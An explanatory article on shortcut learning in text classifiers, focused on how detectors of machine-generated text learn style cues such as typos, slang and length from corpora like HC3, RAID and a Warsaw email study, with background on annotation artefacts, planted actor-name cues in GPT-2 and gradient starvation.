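# Why text classifiers learn style instead of content: the case of human and machine text

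## Style, content and shortcuts in text classification

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories. A spam filter, for example, labels each email "spam" or "not spam". A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, many groups built classifiers that label text "written by a human" or "generated by a language model". Such a classifier is a *detector*, and text generated by a language model is *machine text*.

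Entrants in competitions to detect machine-generated text reach scores of up to 99.9%, even though language models keep improving, which should make detection harder. Yet detectors do noticeably worse on text from outside. In *Are AI Detectors Good Enough?*, Gritsai, Voznyuk and colleagues (2024) reviewed the datasets used to train and compare detectors, and asked whether the high scores come from the datasets' poor quality. If the human text in a dataset consists of hasty forum posts and the machine text consists of tidy paragraphs, a detector can classify nearly all of it correctly by how tidy the writing is.

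### Training and testing

Nobody writes the rules of such a classifier by hand. Developers gather examples, attach the correct label to each, and run a training procedure that adjusts the classifier's internal numbers (its parameters) until its outputs fit the labels. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, give the standard form. For N texts xᵢ with labels yᵢ, and a classifier f with parameters θ, training searches for

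θ* = arg min (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where the loss ℓ is large whenever the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The formula contains texts and labels, and nothing about why a text has its label. Any property that helps to predict the label can therefore lower the loss, be it a misspelling, a favourite topic or a bullet point. Such a property is a *cue*. (Which of the available cues training settles on is a question of its own.)

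A classifier may memorise its training examples, so developers shuffle the collection, train on one part and test on the rest. This in-distribution test catches memorisation well, but it cannot catch reliance on a cue that runs through the whole collection. Suppose that 95% of the human texts contain a spelling mistake and only 5% of the machine texts do. The rule "a spelling mistake means a human" is right 95% of the time on the training texts, and about as often on the held-out texts, because the shuffle spreads the mistakes evenly. But if the rule is applied to essays that people have proofread, it will wrongly label most of them as machine-written.

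A *shortcut* is a cue that predicts the label within one collection of texts but not in texts collected or written differently. Developers need an out-of-distribution test to expose one, meaning a test on texts from another source, topic, generator or prompt.

### The same review twice

Here is a short restaurant review in two versions.

> went to that new noodle place on mill st last nite, waited like 40 mins an the soup came out cold. not goin back lol

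> Last night I visited the new noodle restaurant on Mill Street. After a wait of about forty minutes, the soup arrived cold. I will not be returning.

Both report the same visit, the same wait, cold soup and a decision to stay away. These details are their *content*, the claims, events and arguments that survive a faithful rewording. The texts differ in nearly everything else, including spelling, capitals, sentence length and the choice of "visited" over "went to". These are differences in *style*, which *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) defines as "content-agnostic writing characteristics", such as the number of words in a sentence.

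The line between style and content is not perfectly sharp. The "lol" arguably conveys something about the writer's mood that the polished version loses. But the distinction is clear enough for experiments in which researchers reword a text, check that all its claims remain, and see whether the classifier's output changes.

### The history of the idea

The worry is older than chatbots. Schwartz and colleagues studied the story cloze task, a test of common sense in which a program gets the first four sentences of a story and picks the sensible ending from two. Crowd workers had written both endings. A simple linear classifier, working only from the length, word sequences and character sequences of the endings, picked correctly 72.4% of the time without the story, against 50% for guessing. The best system of the day was only 2.3 points ahead. Each pair of endings came from a single author, so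 differences between authors could not explain the result. People apparently write a little differently when the task is to write a wrong ending: they used fewer pronouns, slightly shorter sentences and more negative words such as "hates". (That last cue is hardly pure style, and character sequences will pick up some content as well.)

A year later, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, found the same weakness in a much busier field. Natural-language inference means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Crowd workers had written one hypothesis per label for each premise. For a caption about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker's contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." The task requires the premise, yet a basic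 text classifier given only the hypothesis labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a more varied collection, it reached 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

The workers' writing habits left cues to the label. When they wrote a contradiction, they tended to use "nobody", "no" and "never". When they wrote something that the premise implied, they tended to keep it short and replace specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The worked example in the SNLI instructions contained both "animals" and "outdoors", so the designers may have introduced some of the cues themselves. Gururangan and colleagues call such traces of the collection process annotation artefacts.

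Systems with access to both sentences seemed to use the same cues. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI items that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7% on the others. Some of that gap could exist because the other items are harder, and a cue's presence in the data does not prove that a model uses it. To test for use directly, Ravuru and Srivastava edited a cue out of an example while preserving the relation between the two sentences, then measured how much the prediction changed. They tested ten cues in MultiNLI on BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained neural networks that many detectors also build on. BERT relied on nine of the cues and RoBERTa on six. One cue that raised the odds of its label tenfold in the data did not change either model's predictions.

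The artefacts persist. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top cues for contradiction. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help either. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on hypotheses written by language models. Language models seem to share writing habits, since a classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked much better on another model's than on human ones.

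In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) treat cases like these, from image recognition as well as language, as examples of the same problem. In their toy example, a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on held-out images with the same arrangement but fell to guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing on held-out images from the same source can't show which of these rules a network has learned.

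A more serious case is a classifier for pneumonia in chest X-rays that had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan. It could then use each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions, even though it had learned little about the disease.

Which rule counts as the intended one depends on who is judging, as Geirhos and colleagues admit. For stars and moons, everybody would say shape, but for a detector the answer is much less obvious. In *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, Geng and Poibeau (2025) observe that human and machine text differ in origin, but a detector has only the finished text, where the two overlap considerably. A language model could have produced either noodle review. Whether there is a difference in content for a detector to learn is therefore an empirical question.

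### How a corpus of human and machine text comes about

Crowd workers wrote the inference data to order, whereas the human half of a detection corpus usually comes from existing text and the machine half from prompting a model on the same topics. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, built an early and widely used example, the Human ChatGPT Comparison Corpus (HC3). They took questions with human answers from existing datasets, including the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", medical and financial advice, and Wikipedia entries recast as answers. They then entered the questions on ChatGPT's web page and kept the replies. The English part holds 58,546 human answers and 26,903 from ChatGPT. The mix of sources also differs between the halves, with about 88% of the human answers responding to questions from the Reddit forum, against about 62% of ChatGPT's.

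HC3 pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions, but the answers differ in much else. Volunteers who browsed the corpus described ChatGPT's answers as formal and the human ones as colloquial, with abbreviations such as "LOL" and "TL;DR". ChatGPT's answers average 198 words and the human ones 143; in medicine the averages are 210 and 93. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) excluded two parts of HC3, including the large Reddit part, because traces of the web-crawling software made the human texts trivial to identify.

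Later corpora often start from whole documents. To build *RAID*, a benchmark of over six million generated texts, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) sampled about 2,000 human documents in each of eight genres, put each title into a template such as "Write a recipe for {title}", and gave the resulting prompts to eleven models. *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection* (2025) instead uses article abstracts as prompts and pairs the output of six models with the human articles. Dugan and colleagues chose not to specify a length or style, to imitate ordinary use. That is reasonable, but it makes length a cue again. The human texts average 379 tokens (words or word fragments), and those from GPT-3 only 186. In M4, another widely used corpus, the average human text is about twice as long as the average machine text, going by the lengths that Gritsai and colleagues list.

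Whether human text has been edited depends on its source. Newspaper articles usually have been, unlike most forum posts, so "human" means something different in each corpus. What "machine" means depends just as much on the prompt. Geng and Poibeau suspect that what people treat as machine text is mostly the output of the most common and most direct prompts, a small part of what the models can write.

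Some of the superficial differences between human and machine texts can be removed. In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) included the length of each human text in the prompt for its machine counterpart, then removed many of the features that usually differ between the two. From the machine texts they removed openings such as "Certainly!" and "Sure!", section titles, bullet points, numbered lists, asterisks and unfilled placeholders like "[your name]". From the human texts they removed web addresses, emojis and article dates. Their detectors were still nearly perfect in-distribution and substantially worse out of distribution.

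### Counting a detector's errors

Morloher, Reschke and Mady (2026), in *Specificity Bias and the Wikipedia Paradox*, report a test on which the usual measures disagree sharply. They gave three language models headlines from the news site HuffPost, told them to write as a plain-spoken local reporter and avoid words like "delve", and collected the human articles behind the same headlines. They cut every text at the first sentence end after 150 words, because a missing full stop would have been enough to reveal the source. The test set held 1,199 human and 3,597 machine texts. Two of the detectors had been trained on HC3 Plus, an extension of HC3 with paraphrases, summaries and translations. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

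| Detector | Human texts labelled human | Human texts labelled machine | Machine texts labelled human | Machine texts labelled machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1,198 | 1 | 1,942 | 1,655 |
| RoBERTa | 679 | 520 | almost none | almost 3,597 |

The *false-positive rate* is the share of human texts that a detector labels as machine text. It is 0.08% (1 in 1,199) for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, and 43.37% (520 in 1,199) for RoBERTa. *F1* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of texts labelled "machine" that are machine text, and recall is the share of all machine texts that the detector identifies. For the machine class, F1 is 0.63 for DistilBERT and 0.93 for RoBERTa. RoBERTa therefore scores higher on F1 even though it labels more than four in ten of the journalists' texts as machine text. The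 mix of human and machine texts in the test set also raises RoBERTa's F1. With equal numbers of each, the same error rates would give 0.82.

After training on a more varied collection, the same RoBERTa network had a false-positive rate of 0.08% and detected 48% of the machine texts. Since the architecture had not changed, the 43% was mostly due to the training texts.

Both detectors output a score between 0 and 1, and the labels come from a threshold, here 0.5. Raising the threshold mislabels fewer human texts as machine text but misses more machine text. *AUROC* does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a detector scores a random machine text above a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But a detector can rank texts well and still mislabel many human texts if its threshold is too low. Dugan and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold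 for a false-positive rate of 5% and report how much machine text it catches. The lowest false-positive rate they could reach for ZeroGPT, a commercial detector, was 16.9%.

### Trained detectors and predictability scores

DistilBERT and RoBERTa, as used here, are *trained detectors*. Developers take a network that has already learned general patterns of language, add an output layer for the two labels, and continue training on labelled human and machine texts. The second family of detectors needs no labelled examples. It uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is, most simply by *perplexity*:

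perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability that the language model gives to each of the n tokens, given the tokens before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Machine text tends to have low perplexity because generators mostly pick likely tokens. Measured with GPT-2 XL, Dugan and colleagues' human texts have a mean perplexity of 21.2, compared with 9.3 for ChatGPT's texts and 13.4 for GPT-4's. But text from the open model MPT averages 66.9. As a result, Binoculars, a detector that uses a refined form of perplexity, detects 99.6% of ChatGPT's texts at a 5% false-positive rate but only 45.2% of MPT's. DetectGPT, a related detector, compares the probability of a text with that of slightly altered copies.

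Ambuj Tewari, a statistician at the University of Michigan, explains in The Scientist that trained and statistical detectors of machine text fail for different reasons. Trained detectors lose accuracy when a text differs substantially from their training corpus. Statistical detectors often rely on assumptions about the model that generated the text, and that model may be secret or may have changed since.

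Trained detectors do better on the usual benchmarks. Gritsai and colleagues fine-tuned one network on each of their collections and compared it with Binoculars. On HC3, the network's F1 score was 0.998 and Binoculars' was 0.931; on a collection of scientific excerpts, the scores were 0.968 and 0.333. This lead is hard to interpret because the network's training and test texts came from the same collection. The network may have learned real signs of machine text that perplexity misses, but it may also have learned the quirks of each collection.

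Perplexity is not fitted to labels, so it cannot pick up quirks in this way, but it still largely measures style. A language model will normally give "nite" and "goin" lower probabilities than the correct spellings, so the misspelt noodle review should look more human than the polished one, though the two have the same content.

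## How training settles on a shortcut: cues planted in film reviews

Real collections of human and machine text contain many cues, and nobody has a complete list of them. This makes it hard to say which cue a trained network uses, or how common the cue had to be for the network to learn it. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a cue themselves. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names as the planted cue in film reviews.

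### Actors' names and sentiment

The task was sentiment classification, or labelling a review as positive or negative. The researchers took reviews from the film site IMDB, located actors' names with a name-recognition program, and cut each review to two sentences, around a name where possible. For each training set they picked one "Good" actor, whose name they inserted into positive reviews, and one "Bad" actor, whose name they inserted into negative ones. One pair, chosen arbitrarily, was Morgan Freeman and Adam Sandler. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, as a classifier on 24,862 reviews, half of them positive.

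Sandler's name is part of a review's content rather than its style. It is still a shortcut, because it stops predicting a negative verdict when the reviews come from any other source.

The test used about 10,000 other reviews, each in three versions that named the original actor, the Good actor or the Bad actor. Only the name differed, so any change in accuracy must come from the name. The table gives the accuracy, averaged over four pairs of actors, when each planted name appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews (about 72).

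| Test reviews | With the Good actor | With the original actor | With the Bad actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A misleading name lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. The classifier mislabeled two out of three negative reviews that mentioned the Good actor.

At 1% of the training data, the four classifiers relied almost entirely on the name and labelled only 1% to 7% of the negative reviews with the Good actor correctly. At 0.1%, or about 24 reviews per actor, Eshuijs and colleagues still report a clear effect. But on negative reviews with the Good actor, two of the classifiers lost about 15 points of accuracy, while the other two lost less than one. Because each pair of actors had only one training run, it is unclear whether the actor or chance made the difference.

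Imperfect cues misled the classifier too. At the same frequency of 0.1%, each name also appeared in some reviews of the opposite class. When only 80% of a name's appearances matched its label, the misleading name still lowered the score by 4 points.

In the main experiment, a planted name matched the label every time it appeared in training, whereas the classifiers were right about 77% of the time on reviews with their original actors. Even an ideal statistician with only these data would have trusted the name. An in-distribution test would not have revealed the shortcut, because so few reviews contain a planted name that the cue could have added at most about half a percentage point to the overall accuracy.

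### Where the network stores the cue

GPT-2 is a transformer, a network that keeps a list of numbers for each token in the text and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer has attention heads, which copy information from one token's position to another's, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately.

To find the components responsible, the researchers ran the classifier on positive reviews containing the Bad actor's name, then on the same reviews with a neutral name of the same length. They then repeated the first run with one component's output replaced by its output from the second, and measured how much the gap between the two label scores changed. A few attention heads in the last layers changed the gap most, and one in the final layer had the largest effect. This head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and it passed label information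 from the name's position to the position where the network outputs its prediction. The heads depended mainly on the feed-forward block of the first layer.

GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the label information can be in place at the name's position before the network processes the rest of the review.

As a check, the researchers took reviews with random names and, along this one path only, copied in the activity that the Bad actor's name produces. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 83.1% to 72.1%, compared with 63.5% when the reviews actually contained the Bad actor's name, so this path accounts for a little more than half the effect. Switching off the heads reduced the average drop in accuracy caused by a misleading name from 30 points to 6, and changed accuracy on reviews with their original actors by less than one point.

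As the planted names became less frequent, their effect spread over more components, and the most important head no longer treated them differently from random names. A name is also an unusually compact cue. A formal tone runs through a whole text, so the model may process it differently.

### The push on each cue

The patching experiment locates the cue but does not explain why training put it there. The simplest classifier that shows the reason is logistic regression. It gives each cue j a weight wⱼ, adds up the weights of the cues in a text, and converts the sum z into a probability p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Let y be 1 for a human text and 0 for a machine text. For the usual logistic loss, the slope with respect to one weight is

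∂L/∂wⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢⱼ

where xᵢⱼ is the value of cue j in text i. Each training step moves the weight a little against this slope. The slope is an average of the error p − y multiplied by the cue, so a text that the classifier already labels correctly and confidently contributes almost nothing, whatever other cues it contains.

In an invented example, half of the texts are human and half are machine text. A typo or slang word occurs in 90% of the human texts and 5% of the machine texts. A content cue occurs in 65% of the human texts and 35% of the machine texts. Within each class, the two cues are independent. Labelling a text human if it contains a typo or slang word, and machine otherwise, is right 92.5% of the time. The same rule applied to the content cue is right 65% of the time.

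A cue counts as +1 when present and −1 when absent. At the start, all weights are zero and p is 0.5 for every text, so the push is 0.425 on the typo weight and 0.150 on the content weight. If training fits the typo cue first, p becomes 0.95 for texts with a typo and 0.10 for texts without one. The average error falls from 0.5 to 0.14, and the push on the content weight falls with it, from 0.150 to 0.041, although the content cue itself has not changed. Half of the remaining push comes from the 7.5% of texts that break the typo rule.

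Small updates still move the weights, so with enough steps this classifier reaches the best weights for its data, which are the log-odds of each cue. A typo adds ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89, and its absence adds ln(0.10/0.95) = −2.25. The content cue adds 0.62 when present and −0.62 when absent. A human text with the content cue but no typo gets −2.25 + 0.62 = −1.63, so the classifier gives it about a 16% chance of being human. The content cue never outweighs the typo cue, so the full classifier assigns the same labels as the typo rule.

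Now suppose that editors go through the human texts and leave typos in only 10% of them. The typo rule, and the classifier with it, falls to 52.5%. Its false-positive rate rises from 10% to 90%. The content rule would still be right 65% of the time, but the classifier makes no use of that. (Detectors that rely on real errors are the subject of the next section.)

### When training favours the worse cue

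In the invented example, the typo cue was the better one. Several lines of research have studied cases where a classifier relied on a cue that was no better than another, or did not use a second good cue.

This shrinking push is called *gradient starvation*. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term to describe how frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Under the definition in *Gradient Starvation* (2020), one feature starves another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens under the logistic loss when two features of unequal strength are coupled, though only for a simplified, very wide network. In a small demonstration of the effect, a network used both coordinates to separate two groups of points in a plane. When the researchers shifted the groups slightly, so that a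 straight line could just separate them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate.

The paper also borrows a thought experiment about a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow. A network trained on the book can learn either chess or how to find red arrows, and once it can find the arrows, it makes no more errors from which to learn chess. Starvation can be useful when the dominant cue also holds in new data, because ignoring weaker cues keeps the network from fitting chance patterns in the training sample.

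Research on *simplicity bias* concerns which cue a network learns first. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a cue's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to use it. They built data with one simple cue, which needed one piece and predicted the label correctly 95% of the time, and many complex cues, which needed six pieces each and always predicted it correctly. The networks scored about 95% on held-out data. Scrambling the simple cue reduced their accuracy to chance, but scrambling all the complex cues made no difference. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple cue and trained on the same number of examples, the networks reached 100%, which shows that they could learn the complex cues.

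*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a cue's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one simulation, the main cue was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. The networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and this excess was greater in deeper networks. With images, drawing one of two shapes larger was enough to produce the effect.

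Hermann and colleagues found hardly any such bias in linear models, which would make logistic regression a poor illustration of it. But in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) got a plain linear classifier to rely on a shortcut. Their data had a stable cue that was always right, a shortcut that was right 90% of the time but ten times as large as the stable cue, and 298 columns of random noise. The classifier labelled all 1,000 training examples correctly, but scored below 40% on new data in which the shortcut was right only 10% of the time. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and fitted the exceptions through their noise.

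The model should have learned the stable cue from these exceptions, like the 7.5% in the invented example. Puli and colleagues attribute the failure to the loss, which keeps falling as margins grow. The large shortcut, combined with some noise, produces large margins with smaller weights than the stable cue would need. The two findings probably differ because Hermann and colleagues' data had no noise columns that a linear model could have used to memorise the exceptions.

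Style cues are plausibly more available than content in text, since a misspelling is visible in one or two tokens, while checking whether an argument holds together takes the whole text. But most of these experiments used artificial numbers or images, so it is less certain how far their results apply to text. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers use data with features they built themselves because there is no general, rigorous definition of a feature.

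Two papers try to get closer to real data. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes measuring availability by how closely a labelling matches the patterns that a network fits fastest. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) argues that transformers have a simplicity bias too. It trains a small model briefly and treats a low loss on an example as a sign that the model has found an easy cue in it, possibly a stylistic one. A low early loss could also mean that the example is easy to classify from the intended features.

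### Data, learner or test

A detector may rely on a shortcut because the training data contain the cue, because the training procedure gives the cue more weight than its statistical value justifies, or because detectors that use it score higher on in-distribution tests. All three can be true of the same detector, but each needs a different fix.

Comparing a network with the best possible classifier for the same data separates the first two explanations. Coloured digits are a popular test case, and *Gradient Starvation* reports a typical result. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images, but the digit's shape matched it in only 75%, because the designers had deliberately corrupted some labels. A standard network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% once the relation between colour and label was reversed. Colour was the better cue in training, so the data are enough to explain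 this result. They cannot fully explain the experiments of Shah, Puli and their colleagues, in which the networks neglected a perfect cue.

Another way is to keep the data fixed and change the learner. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares optimisers, the procedures that turn slopes into weight updates, on digit images with a spurious pixel. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent learned the digits better than the newer optimiser Muon when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright, because it learned the digits and the pixel at a more even pace. Pretraining matters as well. After BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the same examples, Ravuru and Srivastava found three cues at work in BERT but not in RoBERTa, all pointing to the label "contradiction".

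*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) compares standard training with an objective that penalises cues whose relation to the label varies between two parts of the training data. In all nine combinations of dataset and planted shortcut, standard training scored higher on in-distribution tests, by 2.2 to 11.7 points, but lower when the shortcut reversed, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. Both methods used the same texts and adjusted the same parameters, but the alternative also requires labels showing which part of the data each text came from, so the comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the objective.

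The same figures bear on the third explanation. A test can mislead developers who are choosing between networks, even though it changes no weights and so cannot make a network learn a cue. Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the more fragile classifier all nine times. To find out how much this matters for a given detector, developers could repeat the choice among the same trained networks with an out-of-distribution test.

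The most informative experiment for detectors is to remove the suspected cue and train again. If the new detector does well on outside texts, other usable differences existed, and the cue had kept the first detector from learning them. If the new detector does no better than chance, the result is ambiguous, because human and machine text may not differ in content, or the difference may be too subtle for that network to learn from that amount of data.

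Removing one cue can also increase reliance on another. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers on pictures with telltale backgrounds, telltale watermarks or both. Backgrounds alone harmed performance on changed images the most, watermarks alone harmed it much less, and both together fell in between. Removing only the watermarks from pictures with both cues would therefore have made performance worse.

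When human texts are sloppy and machine texts are tidy, that difference is enough to explain why a detector uses style, without any peculiarity of neural networks. The learner's bias toward certain cues matters most in explaining why a content cue would go unused even if it were just as good.

### Larger models and more data

Larger pretrained models are somewhat less prone to shortcuts, but still learn them. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) trained models to recognise whether two questions mean the same thing. The basic version of BERT scored 90.2% on pairs like those in its training data, but 33.8%, worse than random guessing, on outside pairs where shared words are a poor guide to meaning. On these outside pairs, the larger BERT scored 42.9% and T5-3B, which has about three billion parameters, scored 51.2%.

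The average score on five outside tests rose from 61.7% for the larger BERT to 70.8% for T5-3B. Size alone does not explain the gain, because the next smaller T5 scored 69.9%. With a different training method, T5-3B scored 65.1% on the question pairs instead of 51.2%, so the pretrained network had abilities that standard training left unused. Current language models are far larger than any of these, and how they would behave cannot be determined from these figures.

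More training data can help or hurt. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as compression. A rule costs a fixed number of bits L to describe, plus D extra bits for each of the N labels that it predicts imperfectly, so training should settle on the rule with the smallest L + N·D. A complex rule overtakes a simple shortcut once

N > (L_complex − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_complex)

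In a hypothetical case where the complex rule takes 2,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.1 bits per label, training switches from the shortcut to the complex rule at 20,000 texts. If the shortcut predicts the training labels just as well, the complex rule saves no bits per label, and adding more similar data will never cause the switch.

Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on modified digit images switched from one cue to another in the order their theory predicts. The theory also predicts that very large datasets can lead to shortcuts, because they give a network enough data to learn complicated signatures of each source and use them to predict the label, as the pneumonia classifier did with hospitals. A detector could do the same with the quirks of individual forums and news sites.

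## Slang and spelling errors as cues: forum answers and emails

In the invented example with typos, the classifier mislabelled most human texts once editors had corrected them. Two early studies dealt with real texts of this kind: HC3, the collection of human and ChatGPT answers, and a study of emails from the Warsaw University of Technology. Both used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models, now several generations old, so the figures describe how those models wrote by default. The experiments are still useful because both studies removed the most obvious cues and measured how well their detectors did without them.

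### Formal and colloquial answers

Besides formal tone and slang, the volunteers who browsed HC3 for Guo and colleagues noticed that people used irony, metaphors and strings of exclamation marks, while ChatGPT linked its sentences with phrases like "Firstly" and "on the other hand". They also noticed differences in content, with people drifting to other topics, giving opinions and citing particular books and legal provisions, while ChatGPT kept to the question, stayed neutral and sometimes invented a law. A detector trained on HC3 could therefore use some content cues as well as slang.

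Guo and colleagues did not count slang or spelling mistakes, but some of their measurements are related to them. One is vocabulary density,

D = 100 × V / (L × N)

where V is the number of different words in all the answers, L is the average length of an answer and N is the number of answers. The density is 2.33 for the human answers and 1.41 for ChatGPT's. Length explains part of this gap, since longer texts repeat more words and ChatGPT's answers were longer on average. But in the Wikipedia part the human answers were the longer ones, and they still had the higher density (8.21 against 5.55). Misspellings may add to the human figure elsewhere, because "nite" counts as a new word even if "night" is already on the list.

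ChatGPT also used more nouns, adjectives and conjunctions, and fewer adverbs and punctuation marks. Guo and colleagues compare this pattern to that of academic papers and official documents. A sentiment classifier labeled ChatGPT's answers neutral more often, and negative less often, than the human answers.

A formal tone is a more useful cue in some sources than in others. Eight frequent users of ChatGPT, judging one answer at a time, recognised 94% of its answers to Reddit questions but only 61% of its answers in the Wikipedia part, where the human text is also formal. The test used only about 30 questions per source. A fine-tuned RoBERTa network showed the same pattern much more weakly, with an F1 for machine text of 1.00 on Reddit and 0.964 on Wikipedia. Reddit also supplied most of the training data and contained traces of web-crawling software, so tone is not the only possible reason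 for the difference.

### Deleting the telltale sentences

Some phrases are almost enough to identify the writer. Guo and colleagues list "AI assistant" and "I'm sorry to hear that" for ChatGPT, and "Hmm", "Nope" and "My view is" for people. They deleted every sentence containing such a phrase, trained one RoBERTa detector on the original answers and another on the filtered ones, and tested both detectors on both versions and on single sentences. The table gives the F1 scores for English.

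| Training texts | Original answers | Filtered answers | Original single sentences | Filtered single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 0.9982 | 0.9972 | 0.8189 | 0.8100 |
| Filtered answers | 0.9982 | 0.9979 | 0.8717 | 0.8660 |

Deleting the sentences lowered the first detector's score on whole answers by only 0.001. Guo and colleagues conclude that the telltale words do not affect RoBERTa, which seems right for the phrases on their list. But the remaining sentences come from the same writers and presumably contain much of the same slang, missing capitals and misspellings, so the detector could still use many other style cues.

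A simpler detector had fewer other cues to use. It used the method of GLTR, a tool that counts how many of a text's tokens are among a language model's 10, 100 or 1,000 most likely choices. In Chinese, its F1 fell from 0.896 on the original answers to 0.859 on the filtered ones, but in English it barely changed.

On single sentences, the detector trained on filtered answers did about five points better than the one trained on unfiltered answers. Removing the easy phrases may have strengthened the detector's use of cues that also occur in ordinary sentences, as gradient starvation would predict. But filtering also shortens the answers, which makes them more like single sentences, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. A third detector, trained on single sentences, reached 0.984. A single sentence rarely contains an argument, so this detector was presumably using wording,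 topic or traces of the collection process.

### Emails and their generated counterparts

*Impact of Spelling and Editing Correctness on Detection of LLM-Generated Emails* (Gryka, Gradoń and colleagues, 2024), a study from Warsaw, controlled topic and tone more closely. It used 9,885 English and 471 Polish emails from public datasets and the team's own collection, none later than 2022, and left out spam and advertisements. For each email, the model gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 wrote a short summary and labelled the tone formal, neutral or informal. It then wrote a new email from the summary and label alone. An informal email was therefore paired with one of roughly the same length that was also meant to be informal. However, the model was not asked to make mistakes, and most of the generated emails had few or none, while many of the human ones had several.

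The detector was a random forest, a set of decision trees (here 100) that vote on the label. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about measured properties of the email. The forest had 244 such properties, or cues, for English and 220 for Polish, most of them statistics of style and grammar. Another 26 counted errors:

- 17 covered editing errors, such as double spaces, missing spaces after punctuation and wrong capitals.
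- Four covered spelling and two covered grammar.
- Three were general counts, including the total number of errors.

To rank the cues, Gryka and colleagues calculated the mutual information between each cue X and the label Y,

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label, which is one bit when half of the emails are human. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after we know the cue's value. The total number of errors ranked first in English and second in Polish, behind the number of punctuation marks per sentence. Missing spaces, double spaces and typos were also in the top ten for both languages.

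The ranking measures each cue separately and describes the emails, so it does not show how much the forest depends on errors. Gryka and colleagues therefore removed groups of cues and retrained the forest.

| Cues available to the forest | F1, English | F1, Polish |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9885 | 0.9484 |
| All except editing errors | 0.9863 | 0.9227 |
| All except spelling errors | 0.9866 | 0.9413 |
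| All except grammar errors | 0.9881 | 0.9432 |
| All except errors of any kind | 0.9833 | 0.9235 |
| Ten best | 0.9888 | 0.9211 |
| Ten best, no errors of any kind | 0.9707 | 0.8989 |

Going by the reported accuracies, removing the error cues raised the share of mislabelled emails by nearly half in both languages. In English it rose from 1.18% to 1.72%, or by about 107 emails out of 19,770. This loss looks small because the detector made few mistakes to begin with. In Polish the share rose from 5.39% to 7.98%, but that is only about 24 emails out of 942, so the difference between the languages is less certain than the F1 scores suggest.

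Spelling errors mattered more when the forest used ten cues. Excluding them from the candidate cues raised the share of English emails it mislabelled from 1.16% to 3.00%.

In Polish, the editing errors account for the whole loss, since also removing the spelling and grammar errors made no further difference. Some of these editing errors may not be the writers' own, because converting an email to plain text can add a double space or delete a single space.

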